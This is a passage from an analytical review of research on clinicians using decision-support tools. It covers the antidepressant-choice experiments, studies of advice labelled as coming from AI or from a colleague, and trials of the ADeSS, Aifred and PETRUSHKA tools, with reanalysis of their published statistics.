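An average of 0.357 could come from many fair choices or from a mix of best and poor ones. The 2021 paper does not give the breakdown, but it can be estimated from the workshop paper, which scored choices in the same experiment as 0 (worst), 1 (poor), 2 (reasonable) or 3 (best). On that scale, clinicians averaged 1.691 without advice, 1.754 with correct advice and 1.573 with wrong advice.

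Suppose the later scale gave 0 to both worst and poor choices, 0.5 to reasonable ones and 1 to best ones. Let a be the share of poor choices without advice, r the share of reasonable choices and b the share of best choices. The mean on the older scale gives

a + 2r + 3b = 1.691.

The workshop paper also reports a standard deviation of 0.809. Squaring the mean and the standard deviation and adding them gives the average squared score, so

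a + 4r + 9b = 3.514.

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 2r + 6b = 1.823. The newer scale gives another equation, 0.5r + b = 0.357. Solving these two equations gives b ≈ 0.20 and r ≈ 0.32. The same steps work for the other two conditions.

| Condition | Best | Reasonable | Poor or worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 20% | 32% | 48% |
| Correct advice | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| Wrong advice | 13% | 34% | 53% |

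These figures are estimates, since the two papers may have excluded slightly different answers. They suggest that the main effect of wrong advice was that clinicians chose the best options less often. Some may have copied the poor drug at the top of the list. Others may have picked from the whole list, which no longer included one of the best options because the poor drug had replaced it. The paper does not report how often clinicians chose the wrongly recommended drug, which would help distinguish these explanations.

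### The break-even calculation

The published averages can go straight into the break-even formula. With a baseline of 0.357, a score of 0.384 with correct advice and 0.299 with wrong advice, the break-even accuracy is

(0.357 − 0.299) / (0.384 − 0.299) = 0.058 / 0.085 ≈ 0.68.

The simulated system was right 66.7% of the time, just under this threshold, so its net effect was almost zero. It gave two correct recommendations for every wrong one, but each wrong one worsened clinicians' choices about 2.1 times as much as a correct one improved them.

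Jacobs and colleagues did not calculate a break-even point; this one comes from the published means. It is very uncertain because the gain from correct advice was not significant. If the loss stayed the same, a true gain of 0.058, at the top of the interval, would put the threshold at 50%, and a gain of zero would put it at 100%, which no tool could exceed. The threshold also depends on the scoring. On the workshop paper's scale, it is (1.691 − 1.573) / (1.754 − 1.573), or about 65%, which puts the same system slightly above the threshold instead of slightly below it.

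On either scale, a better model would not have helped these clinicians much if they had kept responding in the same way. A system that was right 90% of the time would have raised their average score to about 0.376, and a perfect one to 0.384. The perfect system would have scored 1 on its own, so most of the room for improvement lay in how clinicians used correct advice.

#### How much of the advice clinicians took up

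The actual gain and loss can also be compared with the largest possible ones. Clinicians who always followed correct advice would have scored 1, a gain of 0.643 over the baseline. The actual gain was 0.027, or about 4% of that. Clinicians who always followed wrong advice would have scored 0, a loss of 0.357. The actual loss was 0.058, or about 16% of that. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly measures performance against a baseline without collaboration and the best score that people and AI could reach together.

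Chance could account for much of the fourfold gap between the two percentages, which makes clinicians look more receptive to wrong advice than to correct advice. In a simple model, clinicians replace their own choice with the top recommendation in a fixed share f of cases, whether it is right or wrong. With a baseline score of B, they would score B + f(1 − B) with correct advice and B − fB with wrong advice. The difference between these scores is f, so under this model the published averages imply that clinicians copied the advice about 8.5% of the time.

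This model requires a true baseline of about 0.327, but the measured baseline was 0.357 (95% CI 0.333 to 0.381). The model therefore fits poorly, though the mismatch is small, especially since the scores with advice are also uncertain. The data are stronger evidence that advice had a small effect than that clinicians were especially susceptible to bad advice.

### Placebo, feature-based and heuristic-based explanations

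None of the explanations made correct advice significantly more useful. The placebo and the baseline tied for the lowest score with correct advice, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The last column of the table is calculated from the published means.

| Explanation | Correct advice | Wrong advice | Average with two correct for each wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 0.362 |
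| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 | 0.342 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 | 0.352 |
| Heuristic-based | 0.390 | 0.327 | 0.369 |

When the advice was wrong, clinicians scored significantly below the baseline only with the feature-based explanation (0.262 against 0.357, p = 0.004). They scored 0.298 when wrong advice had no explanation, and the paper found no significant differences between the explanation types. The experiment therefore does not show that feature-based explanations make wrong advice more dangerous. Compared with no explanation, the score with the feature-based explanation could be anywhere from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher, according to a rough 95% interval based on the published margins of error.

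The gap between feature-based and heuristic-based explanations was larger, at 0.065, but its interval also just included zero. Each of these averages uses only one answer per clinician, so the experiment provided much less information about explanations than about advice in general.

Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the feature-based explanation was persuasive because it was short and easy to understand. They cite earlier research in which people judged simpler explanations to be more probable. If they are right, following the usual advice to keep clinical software visually simple could make wrong recommendations more persuasive. Alternatively, psychiatrists may be able to check a prescribing rule against their own knowledge but find a list of items from the patient's history harder to dispute, because the items are true even when the recommendation is wrong. The experiment cannot separate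 these possibilities because the two explanations differed in both length and kind.

In later slides, Jacobs states that clinicians considered feature-based explanations more helpful, although the explanations reduced accuracy. The paper does not support the claim about helpfulness. Clinicians who received wrong advice rated its helpfulness at 3.48 with the feature-based explanation and between 3.36 and 3.38 in the other conditions, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.573). With correct advice, the feature-based and heuristic-based conditions both scored 3.54. The co-design study does not support the claim either, since its primary care clinicians mostly found the feature charts unnecessary.

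### The puzzle of familiarity with machine learning

The 40 clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for the 45 who said they were extremely familiar with it. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that clinicians who know more about machine learning are less likely to use its recommendations.

However, agreement is weak evidence that clinicians used the recommendations, because some would have chosen the same drug anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the same point. Clinicians who were less familiar with machine learning also scored higher. Because two-thirds of the recommendations were correct, clinicians who made better choices would have agreed with the system more often even if they had ignored it.

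Clinicians with greater familiarity were less accurate (r = −0.188) but more confident (r = 0.129), and they rated the tool as more useful (r = 0.317). Oddly, then, the clinicians who agreed with the tool least tended to rate it most useful. They may have been overconfident psychiatrists who liked the idea of such software but trusted their own judgment more.

Careless answering would produce the same pattern. Someone who picks high numbers on every rating scale and chooses drugs with little thought will appear familiar with machine learning, confident and pleased with the tool, but will score badly. An agreement rate of 5% is close to the 4% expected from picking one of 24 drugs at random. Almost 44% of the participants said they were very or extremely familiar with machine learning, which seems high for practicing clinicians in 2019. The paper describes no checks on participants' attention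 or medical licenses, and everyone received a $20 gift card.

None of this proves that anyone answered carelessly. If some clinicians did, the advice would have had little effect on their choices, and the experiment would have underestimated both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice. The break-even accuracy would stay about the same, because both effects would have shrunk by the same proportion.

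The published p-values also can't establish that the relationship with familiarity is real. The paper reports p < 0.0001 for all three correlations, but with 220 people, a correlation of 0.129 would have a p-value of about 0.06. The researchers must have counted each clinician many times, although each has only one level of familiarity. The relationship may still be real, because averaging each clinician's ratings before calculating the correlation could have made it stronger.

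### Other weaknesses of the experiment

#### Who took part

The researchers recruited through social media, including an advertisement on a Facebook page for continuing medical education, and asked participants to pass the invitation on. This brought in 220 usable participants in two days, but people who know each other may have similar training and habits. The paper does not show that the participants represent American psychiatrists as a whole.

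#### The expert panel

By the estimate above, the panel rated nearly half of the drugs chosen without advice as poor, although most participants were psychiatrists. This low baseline raises doubts about the panel's standard for a good choice. Some of the poor ratings may reflect the panel's regional habits rather than bad prescribing.

If the panel's favorite drug was only one of several good options, a competent psychiatrist had little reason to switch to it, which would help explain why correct advice made so little difference. The label "wrong" is probably more reliable than the label "correct", because wrong recommendations conflicted with the patient's other symptoms or illnesses. In the venlafaxine example, published guidelines supported the panel's objection. The finding that wrong advice did harm therefore depends less on the panel's views than does the finding that correct advice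 did not help.

#### Repeated cases

Each clinician saw each case more than three times on average, because the 17 scenarios were based on only five vignettes. The researchers changed the patient's name and age each time, but a patient with the same heart disease and history of failed treatment is easy to recognize. Because the order was random, a clinician might see a correct recommendation first and remember it when they reached the baseline version. That would raise the baseline and hide some of the benefit of correct advice. An earlier wrong recommendation could have had the opposite effect. The researchers controlled for display order in their main analysis, but this does not remove the influence of one version of a case on the next.

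#### Advice from a different model each time

Jacobs and colleagues labeled each recommendation as the output of a different machine-learning model so that clinicians would not form a general impression of the system's accuracy, which would have affected later answers. This made the comparison between correct and wrong advice cleaner, but it also kept clinicians from learning about one tool through repeated use, as they would in practice. A psychiatrist who used one tool for months could notice that it handled heart disease badly and start checking those recommendations. She could also grow used to good advice and stop checking. Participants in the co-design study wanted to decide once whether a tool was trustworthy, which this experiment did not allow.

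The five-drug list also limits how far the results apply to other designs. Even when the advice was wrong, four of the five drugs were reasonable. A tool that showed only the top drug might cause more harm when it was wrong, because clinicians would see no alternative. It might also help more when it was right, because no other drugs would distract them from the best choice.

#### Counting answers as if they were people

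The pairwise comparisons appear to treat every answer as independent, even though each clinician gave up to 17. In an ordinary t-test with two independent groups, the degrees of freedom equal the number of observations minus two. The paper reports 1,601 degrees of freedom for wrong advice against the baseline, 2,301 for correct advice against the baseline and 2,118 for correct against wrong advice. These values imply 893 baseline answers, 1,410 answers with correct advice and 710 with wrong advice, each counted as a separate observation.

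Answers from the same clinician tend to be similar, so they provide less information about clinicians in general than the same number of answers from different people. But ignoring that each clinician appeared in every condition can also make a test too cautious. The main analysis accounted for repeated answers and found a clear overall effect of whether the advice was correct (p < 0.0001). The simpler tests alone are therefore unlikely to explain the harm from wrong advice, but the exact p-value for that harm deserves less weight.

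The same figures show that the analysis covered 3,013 of a possible 3,740 answers. The researchers dropped any answer that named a drug outside the 24 that the experts had rated, which may account for most of the missing answers. Between 19% and 20% of answers were missing in each condition, so these exclusions probably did not create the differences between conditions.

### Later uses of the experiment

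No direct replication or independent reanalysis seems to have appeared by 2026, although the paper offers its raw data on request. The closest thing to a follow-up tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, instead of clinicians. In *Application of GPT-4 to select next-step antidepressant treatment in major depression*, Perlis (2023), who had helped design the original experiment, gave the model vignettes from the project and asked it to rate each drug from best to bad. He ran every vignette five times.

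In 38 of 50 runs (76%), GPT-4 put at least one of the experts' optimal drugs among its best choices. In 24 runs (48%), it also rated a poor or contraindicated drug as good or best. In one run, its answer included a warning that bupropion can make seizures more likely but still listed the drug as a good option for a patient who had had seizures. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that software can give good and bad advice about the same patient in a single answer, much like the experiment's list of one poor drug and four reasonable ones.

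Perlis compares the 76% with the earlier experiment, in which he says clinicians chose an optimal drug for 36% of vignettes. The comparison favors the model, because it could name several best drugs while each clinician had to pick one. The 36% also looks like the average score of 0.357 read as a percentage. The average score would equal the share of best choices only if no clinician had chosen a fair drug, and the share estimated from the two papers is nearer 20%. Perlis also refers to ten vignettes, whereas the 2021 paper describes five, so the two tests may not have used exactly the same cases.

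*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, including the antidepressant experiment. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The antidepressant experiment fits that pattern, although its designers had set the system's score. People with AI also did better than people alone, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but the clinicians choosing antidepressants did not. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favor studies showing this kind of improvement, so the true average may be lower.

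Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis also found no significant effect of explanations, but combining people with AI worked better when the people were more accurate than the AI. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. By the panel's standard, the clinicians in the antidepressant experiment were much less accurate than the system, so they would have had trouble telling its good recommendations from its bad ones.

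*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) also found harm from wrong advice, in a different kind of treatment decision. In its experiment with 259 clinicians from nine US states, inaccurate predictions made clinicians' decisions significantly worse than when they decided alone.

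## Advice labelled as coming from a machine or from a colleague

The 220 clinicians who chose antidepressants knew that every recommendation came from software, so their answers cannot show whether they would have treated a colleague's advice differently. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues, 2023) tested this by showing psychiatrists the same material and changing only its stated source.

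The 83 participants, including 48 residents, all worked in one Canadian province, 69 of them at the same large psychiatric hospital. The experiment's software randomly assigned 42 people to a group that believed AI had produced the material and 41 to a group that believed the patient's own psychiatrist had written it.

All participants read notes from four visits by a fictional patient, Jane Smith, who had moderate depression and social anxiety disorder. After each note, a dashboard showed charts of her symptoms and medication, a summary of the note and a treatment recommendation. The researchers varied the quality of the summary and the recommendation separately. Wrong summaries gave irrelevant details, and wrong recommendations conflicted with treatment guidelines.

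| Visit | Summary | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct: continue the medication that was helping |
| 2 | Correct | Wrong: lower the dose, although Jane was still improving |
| 3 | Wrong: leaves out side effects and major sources of stress | Correct: prescribe a drug for the side effects |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong |

Participants rated each summary's accuracy, its usefulness, how much important information it captured and how confident they would feel using it in practice. They also rated how much they agreed with each recommendation and how confident they were that it was right for Jane. All ratings used five-point scales, with higher numbers being more favorable. The researchers averaged the ratings for each summary and each recommendation. The paper reports the averages for recommendations, and the averages for summaries can be calculated from its regression coefficients.

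| Material | AI label | Psychiatrist label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct summary | 3.39 | 3.81 | 0.42 |
| Wrong summary | 2.75 | 3.15 | 0.40 |
| Correct recommendation | 3.13 | 3.61 | 0.48 |
| Wrong recommendation | 1.75 | 1.86 | 0.11 |

Psychiatrists rated material lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, although Maslej and colleagues had expected them to prefer it. The AI label lowered ratings of summaries by about the same amount whether they were correct or wrong. The difference was significant for correct recommendations (p = 0.003) but not for wrong ones (p = 0.486).

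The label had the largest effect on psychiatrists' ratings of usefulness, agreement and confidence. It had less effect on ratings of a summary's accuracy, and no significant effect on ratings of how much important information the summary captured. Maslej and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists relied on a general impression of AI unless a question made them compare the summary with the full note. But the human label also described someone who had treated Jane and might know things that were not in the note. Psychiatrists could reasonably give that person's recommendation more weight, and this would produce much the same pattern, because they can check a summary against the note no matter who wrote the summary.

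Psychiatrists who said they were more familiar with AI rated its summaries lower, but in the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who said they knew more about machine learning rated the tool as more useful. The two results are hard to compare because only four psychiatrists in the AI group rated their familiarity above the middle of the scale.

### Whether distrust protects patients

The ratings of recommendations give no sign that distrust of AI makes clinicians better at separating good advice from bad, which is when it would work best as a safeguard against AI errors. If anything, psychiatrists distinguished less sharply between good and bad advice when they thought it came from AI. They rated correct recommendations 1.38 points higher than wrong ones under the AI label, compared with 1.75 points higher under the psychiatrist label.

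The data do not establish the claim in the paper's abstract that the AI label lowered ratings of recommendations only when they were correct. The direct test of whether the label's effect depended on correctness was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). A rough 95% interval for the label's effect on the gap in ratings between correct and wrong recommendations runs from a decrease of 0.78 points to an increase of 0.04. The label may therefore have left psychiatrists' ability to tell correct from wrong recommendations unchanged or made it worse, but it is unlikely to have improved it much. Wrong recommendations were also rated close to the bottom of the scale under either label, so the AI label had little room to lower their ratings further.

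Distrust could still prevent some harm without improving anyone's judgment, because a clinician who follows software less often will follow fewer wrong recommendations, though also fewer correct ones. In the earlier invented example, clinicians got 60% of cases right alone, 70% with correct advice and 30% with wrong advice. If distrust halved both effects, they would get 65% right with correct advice and 45% with wrong advice. The break-even accuracy would still be 75%. A tool that was right 80% of the time would now raise the share of cases clinicians got right by one percentage point instead of two, and a tool that was right 70% of the time would lower it by one point instead of two. General distrust therefore reduces both the harm from tools below the break-even accuracy and the benefit from tools above it.

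Maslej and colleagues' experiment was a limited test of this because its errors were fairly easy to catch. Psychiatrists had just read the full note when the dashboard suggested lowering the dose of a drug that was helping. With a subtler mistake, suspicion might lead a clinician to check something she would otherwise have missed. Maslej and colleagues also used only two correct and two wrong recommendations, always in the same order, and did not ask participants what they would prescribe.

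### Rating advice and following it

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, measured ratings and decisions. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists do. Each participant reviewed eight chest X-rays with a short patient history, a list of findings and a suggested diagnosis. The suggested diagnosis was correct in six cases and wrong in two.

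Human experts had prepared all the advice. Half of the experimental conditions attributed it to an AI model called CHEST-AI, and the other half to an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. Both were described as having a record "on par with experts in the field", and each participant saw only one of the two descriptions. Physicians rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source and how willing they were to consult it again. They then accepted the diagnosis, accepted it with a slight modification or replaced it.

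Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when it was labelled as coming from AI (p = 0.001). The difference among the other physicians was smaller and not significant. Both groups rated inaccurate advice lower than accurate advice, by about 1 point among radiologists and 0.4 among the others.

They resisted the inaccurate advice much less when making their diagnoses. Of the radiologists, 27.5% accepted both inaccurate diagnoses and 28.3% rejected both, so the group accepted about half of them. Of the other physicians, 41.7% accepted both and 17.3% rejected both, so that group accepted about 62%. The label made no significant difference in either group, but the margin of error is wide enough that it could have changed the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of two.

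These figures measure acceptance of advice more directly than they measure diagnostic skill. Gaube and colleagues counted physicians as correct when they rejected an inaccurate diagnosis, even if the diagnosis they gave instead was also wrong. The study also had no baseline without advice, so some physicians who accepted an inaccurate diagnosis might have reached it on their own.

Gaube and colleagues call physicians who accepted both inaccurate diagnoses "susceptible", but two cases are too few to tell whether a physician is generally susceptible. If every radiologist had accepted inaccurate advice at random half the time, 25% would have accepted both diagnoses and 25% neither, which is close to the observed result.

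#### Why a low rating may not change the decision

A physician can give advice a low rating without having a better answer, but to reject a suggested diagnosis she has to supply another. If she doubts the suggestion but sees nothing else on the X-ray, it may still be the best answer she has.

The advice may also have affected what physicians noticed on the X-ray. They received it along with the image, before forming their own view, and the inaccurate diagnoses came with plausible supporting findings. Gaube and colleagues suggest that this anchored physicians to the diagnosis and led them to look for evidence in its favor. The difference in results between accurate and inaccurate advice was especially large in two cases where the abnormality was in a place that readers often miss, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. A radiologist with a low opinion of CHEST-AI may still miss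 an abnormality there if the advice draws her attention elsewhere.

A half-point difference in ratings may be too small to change a decision. A physician who accepts any diagnosis she would rate above 4 will accept it whether she rates it 5 or 5.5. Radiologists may also have found the AI's advice convincing but given it low marks because they thought that was the proper professional attitude.

Physicians were less confident in inaccurate diagnoses than in accurate ones, so they had some sense that something was wrong. Clinicians in the antidepressant experiment likewise rated wrong recommendations slightly less helpful but still chose worse drugs. The psychiatrists who rated AI recommendations lower might therefore have followed them just as often as a colleague's. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review, describes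 a similar gap between attitudes and behavior. Four of five studies found that experts considered AI less helpful or trusted it less than non-experts did, but the ten studies of how expertise affected clinicians' actions had mixed results.

### Whether the preference for human advice has weakened

No later experiment seems to have repeated the psychiatrist study with newer AI, so there is no good measure of change over time. The preference was not consistent even in 2023. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports on 222 physicians who received only correct advice. Their ratings of the advice barely differed by label, with radiologists rating AI advice 0.02 points higher and other physicians 0.04 points lower, although the abstract states that physicians rated AI advice higher. Radiologists were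 also 0.32 points more confident in their diagnoses under the AI label. In the 2021 experiment, radiologists had rated the AI's advice lower even when it was correct, so the absence of wrong advice does not readily explain the change.

In a more recent study, clinicians gave higher ratings to answers they believed a human expert had written, but the study's design leaves the cause unclear. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, asked 43 Swedish psychologists and psychotherapists to rate answers to letters from newspaper readers without telling them whether GPT-4 or an expert had written each answer. The clinicians guessed the source correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance. For scientific quality, they gave an average of 3.75 out of 5 to answers they attributed to an expert and 2.93 to those they attributed to AI. The researchers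 did not assign these beliefs at random, so the clinicians may have attributed an answer to an expert because they already thought it was good. GPT-4's answers scored slightly higher on scientific quality than the expert answers, at 3.46 against 3.21, but the difference was not significant.

Surveys suggest that many clinicians who use AI now think well of it. Among the 204 respondents in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians* (2026) who had used AI for treatment planning, 39.2% rated it better than a human, 28.9% about the same and 31.9% worse. Clinicians who had not used AI for treatment planning, perhaps because they distrusted it, are not counted, so these figures cannot show that psychiatrists as a whole have changed their minds.

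#### When knowing the source helps

An experiment in breast cancer screening provides the best evidence that knowing the source of advice can help clinicians catch errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after a first reader, either AI or another radiologist, had marked suspicious areas. The researchers told them which it was in a randomly chosen set of cases. The second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source and 13.6% when they did not (p = 0.029).

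The paper's abstract attributes this improvement to learning that the first reader was AI, but its results section describes the effect of learning whether the first reader was AI or human. Sossavi and colleagues also found that second readers were about twice as likely to reach the right decision after an AI error as after a human one. However, the AI and the human readers made different mistakes, and some of the AI's false alarms may have been easy to dismiss. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the software.

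Knowing the source may have helped the second readers because they had received a summary of the AI's accuracy and common errors before they began, so the label gave them a reason to check for particular mistakes. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, both labels described the same expert performance, and neither indicated where the advice might be wrong.

Even these informed readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. They knew the source in seven of those cases but not in the other six, so the label alone probably does not explain the dismissals.

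Radiologists also seem to discount AI in actual screening. In a Swedish trial with about 55,000 women, a panel of radiologists called back 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged and 14.2% of those whom only a radiologist had flagged for more tests, according to the trade outlet DOTmed. Yet Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* quotes the researchers as saying that recalled women were several times more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged them first. This suggests that the panel may have been too reluctant to act on the AI's flags. But the panel may have recalled only the women with the clearest signs of cancer among those the AI flagged, in which case recalling more of them would have found fewer cancers per woman tested.

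## Antidepressant decision tools in use with patients

The experiments on antidepressant choice described so far ended when a clinician named a drug or rated a recommendation. Three research teams have tested tools with depressed patients, which let them track symptoms and whether patients stayed on their medication. Each team had built the tool it tested.

| Tool | Information entered | What the screen shows | What the clinician may do |
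|---|---|---|---|
| ADeSS | The patient's latest symptom score | Advice to keep or change the drug, and which drug to change to | Ignore any of the advice |
| Aifred | Questionnaires from the patient and the clinician | Guideline steps, and ten treatments in order of predicted remission | Choose any treatment |
| PETRUSHKA | The patient's characteristics, medical history and least acceptable side effects | A ranked list of antidepressants | Choose any drug with the patient |

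### ADeSS: guideline rules for British GPs

The Antidepressant Advisor (ADeSS) applies written rules and makes no predictions. Harrison, Carr and colleagues (2020) took the rules from three British guidelines, as they describe in *Study protocol for the antidepressant advisor (ADeSS)*. The company EMIS built the rules into the record software that many general practitioners (GPs) already use, because GPs often have only ten minutes per appointment.

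Patients rate their symptoms every week in a phone app. At each review, the GP enters the latest score, and the tool advises whether to keep or change the current antidepressant, and which drug to change to. It mentions psychological therapy and exercise first. It recommends only single drugs because, under national guidance, GPs should not start combinations without asking a psychiatrist.

Earlier trials of rule-based software, all outside the UK, had mixed results. Harrison and colleagues cite one in which 41% of patients responded to treatment when computer support was used, compared with 26% when it was not. In another trial they cite, patients recovered sooner and changed drugs less often with the software. A third found no difference in symptoms after six months.

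#### What the GPs did with the advice

*Antidepressant Advisor (ADeSS)* (Harrison, Carr and colleagues, 2023) reports a feasibility study, which tests whether a full trial would be practical. The team recruited 20 London practices, but ten stopped responding before training began. The other ten enrolled 18 patients against a target of 86, and seven of the 18 were at practices with the tool. The pandemic cut recruitment short, and few patients had tried at least two antidepressants, as the study required.

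A trial clinician rated how much of the tool's advice each GP followed. The GP followed every recommended step for four of the seven patients and none for the other three. Some GPs may have disagreed with the advice, but others could not act on it. Almost half of the patients in the study never used the app, so the GP often had no score to enter, and some patients refused a change of drug. Neither problem arises in a vignette, where the information is complete and the patient cannot refuse.

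The researchers surveyed the five practices that had the tool, and three replied. One GP called it definitely helpful and two called it possibly helpful. All three found it at least slightly easy to use, but only weakly supported recommending it for future practice.

Harrison and colleagues found that many patients stayed on a drug that had not helped enough, even when the tool prompted a change. They point to a shortage of follow-up appointments, which patients need when they start a new drug, and suggest that pharmacists could run the tool instead.

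The study, with 18 patients, was too small to show whether the tool improved depression. On the main symptom scale, the groups differed by 0.2 points in the tool's favor, with a 95% interval from 6.9 points better to 6.5 points worse.

### Aifred: a remission probability for each drug

The Montreal company Aifred Health built a system that combines guideline rules with a machine-learning model. The rules come from the Canadian depression guideline and produce new information at each visit as the patient's symptoms change. The model predicts the patient's chance of remission on each of eight antidepressants and two combinations.

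*Development and Validation of a Deep-Learning Model for Differential Treatment Benefit Prediction* (Benrimoh, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on data from 9,042 patients in antidepressant trials. The model uses about 25 items that patients and clinicians can report in short questionnaires, such as age, sleep, guilt, appetite and suicidal thoughts. The screen ranks ten treatments by predicted chance of remission, highest first, and gives dosing advice for each. Guideline treatments that the model cannot assess, such as mirtazapine alone, appear on the same page without a probability.

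Clinicians also see the patient's average predicted chance of remission across all ten treatments and the 43% remission rate in the training data. These figures help because, as the co-design team had found, a single probability is hard to interpret. A feature-based explanation lists the five answers that most influenced each prediction. The developers show probabilities instead of a recommendation so that clinicians will treat them as "one more piece of information" and feel free to choose a different treatment.

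Before the trial, the developers studied the system in a simulation center, where clinicians tried it in staged consultations. Benrimoh and colleagues say the explanations helped clinicians trust the predictions and therefore use them in treatment decisions. Some clinicians thought even an accurate model would be of little use if it found a difference of only five percentage points between the best and worst drugs.

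#### What an AUC of 0.65 means

The model scored an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) of 0.65 on 875 patients whom the developers had kept out of its training. The AUC is the probability that the model predicted a higher chance of remission for a randomly chosen patient who remitted than for a randomly chosen patient who did not. At 0.65, the model puts 65 of 100 such pairs in the right order, compared with 50 for a coin toss and 100 for a perfect model.

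The model only weakly distinguishes patients who remit from those who do not. If a predicted chance of 50% or more counts as a forecast of remission, the model correctly identified 47% of the 380 patients who remitted and 70% of the 495 who did not. It therefore made about 179 correct forecasts of remission and 149 false ones. About 55% of the patients forecast to remit did so, compared with about 37% of the rest. Overall, the forecasts were right for 60% of the 875 patients, while predicting that no one would remit would have been right for 57%.

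The AUC is also limited because it measures how well a model separates patients who remit from those who don't, while a prescriber has to compare drugs for one patient. A model could separate patients fairly well just by predicting that people with severe suicidal thoughts are less likely to remit on any drug, which wouldn't help a prescriber choose between two drugs.

The model ranked escitalopram first for 860 of the 875 patients, or 98%. This was reasonable, because escitalopram had the highest remission rate in the training data and does well in published comparisons. But a fixed rule of trying escitalopram first would have given nearly the same top recommendations. The lower ranks varied more, with venlafaxine second for 368 patients and duloxetine second for 242. Benrimoh and colleagues argue that these ranks would help patients who had already tried escitalopram or could not take it.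 However, the model covers only the initial choice of treatment and does not adjust its predictions after a drug has failed.

### The AID-ME trial

Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, tested the Aifred system in a cluster randomized trial at nine sites in Canada and the United States. The team assigned all of a clinician's patients to the same group, because a clinician who used the system for one patient might apply what she learned to the next. They assigned 25 clinicians to use the system and 22 to work without it, and 27 of the 47 recruited at least one patient.

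The comparison group received more than usual care. Its clinicians had the same guideline training and received the same patient questionnaires in document form, but they did not see the system's guideline steps or predictions. The clinicians knew the group assignments, but the patients and the raters who scored depression did not.

The analysis included 61 patients, 42 whose clinicians had the system and 19 whose clinicians did not. After up to 12 weeks, 12 of the 42 (28.6%) were in remission, compared with none of the 19 (p = 0.01). Symptoms fell by at least half in 40.5% of patients whose clinicians had the system and 15.8% of the others, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.06).

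The remission result depends heavily on the fact that none of the 19 patients in the comparison group remitted. Benrimoh and colleagues say that a remission rate of about 10% would be normal for patients like these, most of whom had recurrent depression, so they would have expected about two remissions in that group. With two, the same statistical test would have given a p-value of about 0.19. The test also treated patients as independent, although some shared a clinician. The correction for this would probably be small, because there were only two or three patients per clinician.

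Recruitment is a more serious concern. Clinicians enrolled patients after learning which group they were in, and 53 patients entered the group with the system but only 21 entered the other. Clinicians with new software to try may have been keener to recruit, chosen different patients and put more effort into their care. The two groups had similar depression scores at the start but may have differed in other ways.

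#### How often clinicians looked at the predictions

The system recorded which parts clinicians opened at each visit.

| Visit | Logged in | Opened the guideline steps | Opened the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First treatment visit | 88% | 69% | 67% |
| Week 2 | 80% | 80% | 7% |
| Weeks 4 to 6 | 74% | 74% | 0% |
| Week 8 | 71% | 68% | 3% |
| Week 12 | 56% | 47% | 0% |

The trial required clinicians to log in at every visit and reminded them if they forgot, so the first column is weak evidence of how often they would use the system by choice. The developers intended the predictions only for the first two visits, which explains the steep drop in the last column. Of the 16 clinicians who had the system and recruited patients, 13 opened the predictions at least once.

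These are records of what clinicians opened. The trial's results do not include how often clinicians prescribed the top-ranked drug, or how often they would have prescribed it anyway. Escitalopram ranked first for almost every patient and is a common choice, so even if clinicians had usually prescribed the top-ranked drug, that would have revealed little about whether the predictions influenced them.

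After the first visit, clinicians mostly used the guideline steps, which reminded them to check progress and adjust treatment. Much of any benefit could have come from these reminders. Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge that the trial cannot separate the effects of the system's parts.

#### The developer's role

Aifred Health's staff largely ran the trial. Benrimoh, one of several researchers who were employees or shareholders of the company, trained the clinicians in both groups, supervised the analysis and wrote the first draft of the paper. As precautions, the team fixed the main outcome in advance, used raters from the hospitals' research teams and had university statisticians review the analysis plan. The trial ended early because money ran out after pandemic delays, not because the results looked good. The developers call for independent researchers to repeat the trial with more patients.

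### PETRUSHKA: a ranking that includes the patient's preferences

PETRUSHKA, developed at the University of Oxford, asks patients which side effects they most want to avoid. *Extending the Impact of Mood Disorder Care Through Treatment Optimization and Accessibility* describes patients ranking their top "deal-breaker" side effects. The clinicians in the co-design study had also wanted patients' preferences to affect the recommendation. The tool's other inputs include age, weight, smoking, severity of depression, earlier treatment, childhood maltreatment and physical illnesses. It takes about three minutes to use, according to the GP magazine Pulse.

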